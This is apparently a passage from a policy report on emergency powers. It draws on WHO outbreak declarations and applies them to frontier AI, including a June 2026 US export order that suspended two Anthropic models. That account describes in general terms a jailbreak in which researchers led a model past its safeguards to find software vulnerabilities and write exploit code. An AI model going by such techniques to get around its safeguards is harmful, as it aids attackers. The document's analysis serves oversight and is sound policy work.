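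In late July an infected traveller flew from Liberia to Lagos, and two American aid workers fell ill. The committee met for the first time on 6 August and unanimously advised a declaration, which followed two days later. The experts caused almost none of the delay, because nobody had asked for their advice for four months. An independent panel that reviewed WHO's performance in 2015 called the delay unjustifiable. WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa (2014-2015) IHR Emergency Committee* records the end of the emergency on 29 March 2016, by which time more than 11,000 people had died.

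In *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses*, Hoffman and Silverberg (2018) compared this outbreak with influenza and Zika and suggested that the alarm came sooner when Americans were among the infected. Three outbreaks are too few to prove that, but the timing in 2014 is consistent with it.

### COVID-19

WHO's emergency committee on the new coronavirus had 15 members, according to *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* by Jee (2020), who was one of them. When the committee met on 22 January 2020, China had reported 557 confirmed cases, and members split roughly evenly on whether to declare an emergency. Tedros, WHO's Director-General, asked them to continue the next day, when China closed off Wuhan, but they were still divided. Villarreal (2022) notes that they asked the Chinese authorities for more data. Several members thought it was too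 early to declare an emergency because the only options were to declare one or not, and the committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert.

Tedros did not declare an emergency. When the committee met again a week later, the virus was spreading between people in several other countries, and he declared one with the members' support. Confirmed cases had risen fourteenfold in that week, partly because testing had increased.

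WHO's members later commissioned an inquiry, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf. In *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), the panel concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January. It judged governments' actions after the declaration more harshly, calling February 2020 a lost month. Many governments restricted travel from China, then waited for cases of their own before expanding testing or buying protective equipment. In the United States, the first official test kits were faulty, and regulators waited until 29 February to let other laboratories use their own tests more freely.

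Many governments took strong measures only after 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. By then there were more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. The word "pandemic" had no legal effect under the IHR at the time, whereas the declaration in January did. Taiwan, one of the governments that did well early on, had opened its epidemic command centre on 20 January, before either announcement.

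The week's delay in January may therefore have mattered less than it seems. In the simulation of China's outbreak, the benefit came from starting the measures a week earlier, so an earlier declaration would have saved lives only if governments had acted on it.

### Mpox in 2022

Britain told WHO on 7 May 2022 about a patient with mpox, a relative of smallpox, who had recently been in Nigeria. Cases with no link to Africa soon appeared across Europe. On 23 June, WHO's emergency committee advised against declaring an emergency. When it met again on 21 July, six members favoured a declaration and nine opposed it.

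Tedros declared an emergency two days later. He said that the virus was spreading rapidly around the world in new ways that scientists understood poorly, and that the outbreak met the legal criteria. He said he was breaking a tie, although most of the committee had opposed a declaration. No Director-General had previously declared an emergency without the committee's backing.

WHO published both groups' arguments. Opponents pointed out that the disease was rarely severe and that most cases were in a dozen countries, among men who have sex with men. They feared that a declaration would stigmatise those men and cause a rush for scarce vaccines. Supporters thought that countries were missing cases and that the world had a moral duty to use every available tool, which it had failed to do early in the HIV epidemic.

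The United States declared its own emergency twelve days later, so at least one large government acted on the warning. New cases peaked in August and then fell, but changes in behaviour, vaccination and growing immunity would have reduced them anyway, so nobody knows how much the declaration helped. WHO had published the arguments on both sides, though, so outsiders could judge whether Tedros had good reasons to overrule the majority.

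### Declaring before the committee met

In 2026 Tedros went further and declared an emergency without waiting for a committee. According to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), WHO received an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. A laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, a rarer cause of Ebola disease, on 15 May. Tedros consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda and declared the emergency early on 17 May. The committee met two days later and agreed with him (WHO, 2026).

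His published reasons, in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), are a good model for a decision made with little evidence. He addresses the three parts of the legal definition in turn. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two travellers with no apparent link had fallen ill in Kampala within a day. Both facts suggested an outbreak much larger than the official count. The statement listed what WHO did not know. When a reported case in Kinshasa turned out to be negative, WHO corrected the text and printed the old wording beside the new.

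The quick declaration did not stop the epidemic. By 17 November Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), making this the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) found that when officials confirmed the epidemic, it was already five times as large as the West African outbreak was when announced in 2014. The most widely available tests in Congo often missed this virus, there was no approved vaccine, and fighting kept health teams away. Uganda, which had far fewer cases to begin with, had no new ones from 16 July until at least late August.

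Foreign governments also ignored WHO's advice, issued with the declaration, not to restrict travel. Within days, the United States banned entry from three countries by nationality and Canada suspended immigration documents for their residents, as Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) recounts. Donors pledged money quickly, but Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, alleged on 28 May that the pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million in a week.

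### The charge of overreaction in 2009

WHO's critics in 2009 thought it had acted too quickly. They objected more to Chan's decision on 11 June to move a separate six-phase influenza scale to its top phase, meaning a pandemic, than to the PHEIC in April. Several governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect at that phase. The virus proved mild for most people, and those governments were left with millions of unused doses.

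In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. A *BMJ* investigation reported that drug companies had paid experts who helped write WHO's pandemic guidance. WHO was keeping the names of its emergency committee members secret, so outsiders could not check them for similar ties.

Chan replied that commercial interests had played no part in her decisions. WHO said that the phases measured how far a virus had spread, not how severe it was, and that it had withheld members' names to protect them from outside pressure. In 2011, a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, an American physician, found no evidence of commercial influence, but criticised the secrecy and the lack of a measure of severity. WHO now publishes committee members' names. A later WHO-sponsored study estimated that the pandemic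 killed about as many people as seasonal influenza but took more years of life because the victims were younger.

The April declaration looks reasonable given this evidence, since a new virus was spreading and nobody yet knew how deadly it was. The mistake was to commit governments to expensive purchases based on how widely the virus had spread. WHO later separated national actions from its global influenza phases. *To tier or not to tier* describes this change as a rollback of WHO's authority after a strong backlash.

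### Inconsistent criteria and political pressure

Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, examined 66 committee statements on nine events to see which of the three legal criteria each committee had used to justify its advice. Committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely, applied them differently from one event to the next, and failed to explain which ones an event had met. Mullen and colleagues want standard guidance on what the criteria mean, and they want every statement to clearly justify each one.

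The Ebola outbreak that began in Congo in 2018 shows the problem. In April 2019 the committee advised against a declaration because it would bring "no added benefit", which is not one of the criteria. In June the virus crossed into Uganda, but the committee again advised against a declaration, partly out of concern for Congo's economy. CIDRAP's *WHO declares public health emergency over DRC Ebola* reports that Tedros declared an emergency in July, days after the first case in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border. Under the legal definition, the spread to Uganda would seem to matter more than the case in Goma.

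Such decisions can look "more political than technical", as Durrheim, Gostin and Moodley put it in a *Lancet* article quoted in Medical Brief's *Process to declare international public health emergency needs reform*. The committee's worry about Congo's economy was reasonable, because trade restrictions hurt people. But it belongs in an open discussion of costs, and a committee that can only answer whether an emergency exists can act on that worry only by letting it influence the answer without saying so.

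The Independent Panel recommended clear, published criteria for declaring an emergency and a committee that is open about its membership and methods. It wanted the Director-General to take precautionary action where warranted, especially with respiratory infections, and to tell countries on the day of the declaration what each should do. Reviewers of the Ebola response asked for an intermediate level of alert in 2015, as did the COVID-19 committee in 2020, but governments rejected an early alert when they amended the rules in 2024.

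### An illustrative set of rules for AI

The rules below apply to the emergency level of the illustrative three-level scheme. The right-hand column compares each rule with WHO's experience.

| Rule | Support from outbreaks |
|---|---|
| The unit's director, or any two of five advisers, can require a decision | Strong, from Ebola in 2014 |
| One named official decides and can act before the advisers meet | Moderate, from mpox in 2022 and Ebola in 2026 |
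| The official answers within 24 hours | Strong for having a deadline, none for this length |
| The official publishes reasons the same day, and the advisers publish their votes and arguments within a week | Strong for reasons, moderate for votes |
| A lower level, the alert, is available throughout | Many reviewers recommend one, but WHO has never had one for all diseases |
| A declaration starts a fixed list of cheap steps | Strong, from influenza in 2009 and COVID-19 in 2020 |
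| It ends after 30 days unless renewed, and the official can renew it only twice | Strong for a limit on renewals, none for these numbers |

WHO's record covers only nine declarations, and a PHEIC doesn't give WHO the power to force anyone to do anything. An AI declaration might let officials restrict a company's product, so a mistaken one would do more damage. This is a reason to have stronger checks than WHO does, and to apply most of them after the decision so they don't delay it.

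### One decider and five advisers

A single official can declare an emergency at any hour and can't blame a committee for the result, but might favour a friendly company or punish an unfriendly one. Advisers can expose such bias, though the quality of their recommendations depends heavily on how many votes are required. Suppose each of five advisers independently recognises a real emergency 70% of the time and mistakes a false alarm for one 20% of the time. If three votes are required, they will recommend a declaration in about 84% of real emergencies and 6% of false alarms. If all five are required, they will recommend one in almost no false alarms but in only about 17% of real emergencies.

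| Votes needed | Recommend a declaration in a real emergency | Recommend one in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 97% | 26% |
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 6% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | Less than 0.1% |

A panel that needs unanimity would miss five real emergencies in six, even though its members are fairly good judges. Two votes are enough for a minor step, such as forcing the official to answer in writing. Three are better for a formal recommendation to declare an emergency. Real advisers would do worse than these figures because they would all read the same test reports and could make the same mistake.

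Finding neutral advisers will be harder than in public health. WHO requires committee members to disclose personal, financial and professional connections, as it did for its July 2019 meeting on Congo (WHO, 2019). Many people who understand frontier models work for a developer, own its shares or rely on it for access to its models, so banning them all would leave a weak panel. A workable compromise is to publish every member's interests and bar members from voting on a model made by their own company or a direct competitor.

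Some of the evidence will be secret, but the official can still publish an answer to each of the scheme's four questions and withhold the method of attack. The advisers should publish the arguments and the number of votes on each side, without saying how each adviser voted. Africa CDC was less open about the continental mpox emergency it declared in August 2024. *From PHEIC to PHECs* notes that 15 of the agency's 20 advisers took part, but that it has not disclosed how they reached their recommendation or weighed the criteria.

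### A deadline that allows "not yet"

The COVID-19 committee had some reason to want more data in January 2020, but it had no fixed date for reconsidering the question. A rule for AI should set one. The official could declare an emergency, decline to declare one, or name the missing evidence and decide within another 48 hours.

GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, would be at the alert or emergency level depending on whether its safeguards hold. An official asked to decide before anyone had tested them could reasonably answer "not yet", order the test, and decide again two days later with the result. Without the time limit, the decision could be delayed as long as it was with Ebola in 2014.

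If the official can't be reached within two hours, the decision should pass to a named deputy. A stricter design would treat a failure to respond as a declaration. That would remove the incentive to avoid the call, but an emergency could then begin without anyone having chosen it. WHO's experience doesn't show which design is better, and a government's choice should depend on how severe the powers are.

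Officials who dislike hard decisions could also leave every serious case at the alert level, a risk that no outbreak has tested. The deadline helps, because the director can require a decision about the next level even while an alert is in force.

### What a declaration should start

The COVID-19 declaration committed governments to almost nothing, and many did very little in February 2020. In June 2009, by contrast, the influenza phases committed some governments to large purchases before they knew how severe the disease was. Declaring an AI emergency should therefore automatically start only steps that are cheap and easy to reverse. Any restriction on a model would need a separate decision, with its own reasons.

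The actions triggered automatically by a declaration might include warnings to every affected sector within six hours, a permanent line to the developer, a daily meeting of the responsible agencies, and the release of money the legislature has already approved. WHO had a similar fund in May 2026, but Director-General Tedros had approved only $3.9 million from it by the third day after the declaration.

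Recipients also need instructions that fit their situation. Within five days of the 2026 declaration, WHO issued separate recommendations for countries with the virus, their neighbours and all other countries (*First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola*, 2026). In an AI emergency, a hospital running outdated software needs different advice from a bank with its own security team.

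### How an emergency ends

In 2026 the Ebola committee met in May, August and November, matching the three-month expiry of its recommendations. But expiry does little to limit a measure if the same person can renew it indefinitely. The polio emergency declared in 2014 is still in force after more than 40 committee meetings, though under the IHR its temporary recommendations should have lapsed years ago. Polio may deserve the attention, but an emergency that has lasted twelve years no longer signals that something has changed. American presidents have similarly renewed a national emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, more than 40 times.

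For that reason, under the illustrative rules, the official could extend an AI emergency to 90 days at most, and only the legislature could extend it further. The exact limit is a judgement, but it should probably be shorter than the four to seven months open-weight models take to catch up in cyber tasks, because the situation will have changed by then.

Setting stand-down conditions on the first day could end the emergency sooner. For a model that can break into hospital networks, the emergency might end once the main flaws have patches and most hospitals have installed them, or once new safeguards have withstood two weeks of attacks by government testers. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears, restrictions on the original model become mostly pointless and should end, but hospitals will need the warnings even more. WHO made a similar distinction in September 2025, when it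 ended the second mpox emergency but kept longer-term recommendations in place until August 2026.

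## Legal powers to order, restrict and halt

If a declaration triggers only minor steps, restricting a model requires a separate decision and a law that allows it. In June 2026 the US government had no law written for this purpose. It used an export rule instead, and two models went offline worldwide.

### Seven powers, from mildest to strongest

| Power | What it achieves | What it costs | Open-weight and foreign models |
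|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Officials learn what the developer knows, such as test results and who has access | Staff time, and secrets in government files that thieves may want | Nobody has a full list of who downloaded an open model, and a foreign company can ignore the demand |
| Require testing access | Government testers can check the developer's account and its safeguards | Engineers' time, and some risk of a leak or an accident | Anyone can already test an open model, but testers get a foreign closed one only as customers do |
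| Order better security | Theft and escapes become harder, and safeguards block more misuse | Slower research, and more refusals of harmless requests | Useless once the parameters are public |
| Delay a release | Defenders get time to repair their systems | Users wait, and the developer loses sales | A foreign rival may release an equivalent first |
| Restrict who may use it | Defenders keep the model while most attackers can't get it | Identity checks, and a risk of favouritism | An open model has no accounts to close |
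| Withdraw it | Misuse through the developer's service stops | Products built on the model stop working | Downloaded copies keep working |
| Halt training | A dangerous ability may never appear | Idle chips, intrusive inspections and lost research | Foreign runs continue, and anyone can train a downloaded model further |

The order reflects how far each power intrudes on a company, not its cost. A short halt to training can be cheaper than a withdrawal. Leaving 100,000 chips idle costs $4.8 million a day at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, but the developer can save its progress and resume later, and no customer depends on the model yet. If a model in training takes over a test network, a three-day halt may therefore be a smaller step than recalling the finished product a few months later.

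The powers to obtain information and to get access for testing are the most useful ones for a response unit, because officials need evidence before they can justify anything stronger. Both powers also cost little. A legislature that can agree on only two powers should choose these.

A government can partly restrict access to open-weight models by ordering websites within its borders to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running them. That would slow casual users, but a serious attacker would already have a copy. The government can also block a foreign company's service, but this doesn't stop an attacker abroad from using it.

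### The June 2026 shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

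Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which set off what Rasser calls a 24-hour scramble.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or transferring it to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer suing over the order, so its account comes from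 one side of the dispute.

The letter did not mention American users, but they lost both models too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Checking passports at login would not have solved this. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that requests also arrive through customers' internal tools, coding software and autonomous agents, any of which a foreign employee may be using.

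The order also cut off partners who were using Mythos 5 to protect their systems, even though the reported technique concerned Fable 5. UK AISI lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### The case for the order and the case against it

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Six days later, the government had still given no official public explanation, Duncan (2026) reported in *The Washington Post*.

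David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the export order, reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon usable. By his account, officials issued the order reluctantly and as a last resort, after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or pull the model.

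Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. No tester had found a universal jailbreak. The company argued that no developer could release a new model if every such finding justified a recall.

It later ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

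There is a reasonable argument for acting first. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless describes a sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, in which the government stops the export and settles the technical merits afterwards. Officials could not rule out that Friday that a technique which had opened a small gap in the safeguards would also open a larger one.

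But they could have run Amazon's prompts on a few rival models, which takes hours rather than weeks. If Anthropic's results are right, an attacker could have switched to another model, so the shutdown averted almost none of the possible loss. That would put r close to zero in the rule for acting under uncertainty, and no probability of danger would have justified the cost. However, the results come from the company with the most to gain from them. In late July, Rasser still found it unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

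### How the controls came off

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June with a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter said that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026). American organisations that defend critical infrastructure could again use the less guarded model, but the public still could not use the guarded one. This was a reasonable way to handle a capability that helps both attackers and defenders, though it would have been more useful two weeks earlier.

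Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

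Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it also stops harmless coding work more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the shutdown is even harder to justify.

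The company promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, help from its own engineers, and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. The draft scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
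- how easily others could find it

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on how much it helps users beyond existing tools. If a single prompt was enough, officials would have had a stronger argument on the effort needed. A government shouldn't let developers alone set such a scale, but even a rough one would have given the two sides specific points to debate.

Lutnick's letter reserved the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. It set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The precise terms of the commitments are secret.

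### Whether access to a model is an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Such letters take effect at once and need no public rulemaking. The Commerce Department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries of concern.

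Whether export controls cover a hosted model depends on what the company is considered to have exported. Rozenshtein distinguishes the model's parameters, its answers, and access to the running model. The parameters fit the law best, because whoever has them has the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign engineers, including some who might be needed to fix the problem.

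Some answers might also count as controlled technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. Code for breaking into a network could arguably qualify. However, Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers.

The government's case is weakest on access. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule applies only if the technology is "released", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a chatbot releases anything. A user never sees the model's parameters, architecture or source code. The department stated in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the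 Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that members thought it lacked that power.

The government could reply that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the regulations exclude the compiled form of ordinary software from the deemed-export rule, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it, and it is hard to see why distillation should be treated differently.

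The order was also very broad. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. Four House members from both parties questioned him about the order in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Their twelve questions included whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process, whether it had tested other models to the same standard, and what would lead it to lift the order.

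Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible, and Mayer Brown accepted that the fear of foreign military use had a factual basis. Even so, most of the available arguments support the order's critics. But a court might have sided with the government, because judges often defer on national security and the export statute exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

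No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in Washington on 23 June. Its platform depended on Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to set the order aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under the export statute, among other laws.

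Anthropic did not join the suit. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion filed it, and Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department can therefore send the same kind of letter again, and the company that receives it will be no surer of its rights than Anthropic was. Emergency restrictions will often end before an ordinary lawsuit is decided, so any law that creates them needs its own faster form of review.

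### Other emergency laws

The main American alternative to export control is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). If a threat comes largely from abroad, the act lets the president declare a national emergency and block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Sanctions on Russia under this law already cover some cloud services. But the law exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and it is poorly suited to cases where an American company's model threatens Americans. The *Harvard Law Review* essay describes IEEPA as an even weaker legal basis than export control.

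The Defense Production Act was written to make companies produce things, so it suits milder measures better and is a poor basis for ordering a company to stop. President Biden's cancelled AI order relied on the act's information-gathering power. The act also lets the government put its own contracts first, which could help get computing power to defenders quickly. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically, so the unit's lawyers should check that a power is in force before relying on it.

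The European Union has the most complete set of powers over general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, require access to a model, and evaluate it directly or through outside experts. It can then ask the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Before asking for these measures, it can hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. This is close to what Lutnick and Anthropic negotiated, except that the EU procedure is in published law. The weak point is speed, because the steps suit a careful investigation and have no deadlines measured in hours. The powers also mostly concern models on the EU market, so a model that an American company uses only in the United States is largely out of reach.

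Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. Ministers can make emergency regulations if an event that has happened or is about to happen threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. They must also be satisfied that existing law is too slow or too weak. The regulations can requisition property and prohibit almost any activity. They lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

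These are good safeguards, but the act would be hard to use for a capability jump. Ministers did not use it even for Covid-19. An official would have to argue that a model nobody has misused is about to cause serious damage. New offences under the regulations can carry at most three months in prison, and the model may be running in another country.

China's Emergency Response Law covers an emergency in four stages, from preparing for it and watching for early signs to the rescue effort and rebuilding afterwards. The law was not written for AI, but the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Providers of public generative AI services that can influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before launch,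 so officials can stop a release by withholding approval.

Chinese officials have the formal power to act earlier than American ones, but their pre-release assessments concentrate on political content, discrimination and ordinary security. The paper recommends that regulators add tests for catastrophic risks. Without them, the power to block a release is of little help against those risks.

### Proposals for new powers

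On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations that cover nearly the whole range of powers. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

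These recommendations are not yet law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. The cap is the most ambitious part because it would apply to work inside a company before any release. It also requires measuring how far AI systems are automating research, and existing measurements vary considerably with the method.

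A state shutdown power, unlike a national one, could bring a state into conflict with the federal government. California might order a model off while federal agencies were relying on it to repair their networks. Congress could also override the state. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), includes a section on "federalization" of state laws on model development. It would establish CAISI in law and provide for independent audits of frontier developers. CAISI's listed duties are mostly testing, guidance and voluntary standards, and none of the draft's section headings refers to emergency orders. If Congress passed a similar bill and displaced California's law, the country could have better testing but nobody with clear authority to act on the results.

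The AI Kill Switch Act addresses the order itself. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House after AI agents broke into outside systems. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) summarises its main terms:

- Companies must be able to shut down their models, and to suspend accounts, users or patterns of activity that pose a risk.
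- A company that uses one of these controls must report it to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days.
- The secretary can order corrective action after finding that a covered incident has occurred.
- Fines run up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations.

The requirement to build selective controls is the best part of the bill, because in June Anthropic could cut off access for everyone within hours but could not cut off only one group. The fines are also large enough to influence a frontier developer. Defying an order for 18 days could cost $360 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. But 15 days is far too long a deadline for reporting that a company has just pulled a dangerous model. A power that depends on an incident might also be unavailable when capabilities jump without one,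 as with Claude Mythos Preview.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary government access to new models with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties. This would fill the gap among the milder powers, but it would give more control to an agency that also wants to use the models' capabilities.

The Commerce Department could improve matters without any of these bills. Mayer Brown suggests that it use a temporary category of the export control list to publish the technical characteristics that concern it. Developers would then know what might trigger a restriction, and the rule would apply to all of them. But the rule would still rest on the disputed claim that access is an export, and it could not protect Americans from misuse by other Americans.

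### Political abuse, industry capture and the lack of a lawful tool

Any administration could abuse a power to halt commercial models. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation for protected speech. In a separate case, a divided appeals court panel in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

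Nobody has shown that the June order was also retaliation. Some evidence suggests it was, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and Commerce lifted the order on Anthropic fairly quickly, which points against retaliation. The public cannot tell whether the order was retaliatory because officials disclosed neither their tests nor their standards.

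Capture is also a danger. Rasser argues that letting a private company's unvalidated claims decide a public outcome is capture, and that the lack of a proper institution makes it more likely. Amazon had reasons not to exaggerate, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but a direct competitor making the same phone call would have reason to exaggerate. A developer can also gain influence over its regulator more subtly, by offering help. After June, Anthropic promised staff, computing power and expertise to the government testers who will assess its next model. The testers need that help, but they should be able to do a basic assessment without it.

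Lacking a suitable legal power is also dangerous. Suppose a universal jailbreak let anyone use a public model to break into hospital networks, and the developer insisted that its safeguards were adequate. Officials could only plead with the company or stretch a law meant for something else, which a court might block within days. The events in June also showed that officials will intervene without a proper law, using whatever power is available and without the checks that a purpose-built law would contain.

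Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process based on technical facts. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, along with protection against political favouritism. Licensing may burden a large developer less than its smaller rivals, so Anthropic's support does not prove that the idea is good. But the events of June support a narrow emergency power with strict conditions more than they support broad discretion or no power at all.

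### Conditions for using the power

The rules below are illustrative. They would apply to any order that delays, restricts or withdraws a model, or halts its training.

| Safeguard | Rule | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written finding | The order states the danger, the legal basis and the condition for lifting it | The letter named a military intelligence risk but gave no technical details |
| Disclosure of evidence | The company gets the prompts and test results with the order | Anthropic had only verbal evidence |
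| Narrowest measure | The official explains why each milder power would fail | The order covered two models and nearly all foreigners |
| Short expiry | The order lapses after 7 days unless a reviewer extends it, for at most 30 days at a time | House members had to ask what would end it |
| Fast independent review | A judge with two technical advisers rules within 72 hours of a challenge by the company or a customer | Customers had no say, and Legion's suit ended without a ruling |

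The risk of spreading a dangerous technique is a reason to keep evidence from the public, but a poor reason to keep it from the developer, which already has the model and needs the technique to fix the fault. If the evidence comes from a secret source, officials can give the developer the technique without saying how they learned of it.

A written finding need not cause much delay, since one page is enough for a first order. Review is harder to get right, because a judge may defer to any official who mentions national security, and the technical advisers need the same conflict-of-interest rules as those who advise on a declaration. The order should stay in force during the review so that a company can't delay compliance by filing a challenge. The 7-day and 72-hour limits are guesses, and a government should adjust them after a few exercises.

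Under these rules, Amazon's report would have gone to the unit's duty officer, and testers would have run the same prompts on Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 that day. If the other two had matched Fable 5, as Anthropic later found they did, officials could not have written a convincing finding to justify a shutdown. They would have sent Anthropic the prompts and asked for a fix.

If Fable 5 had instead produced attacks that no other available model could, the official could have ordered Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 for seven days. Fable 5 already sent some requests to a weaker model, so this would have extended an existing safeguard. Legion's software developers in Canada could have kept working, and the partners defending critical infrastructure could have kept Mythos 5. If testers had found that the jailbreak also got around the new restriction, the official could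 still have ordered a full withdrawal.

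## What to do in the first two weeks

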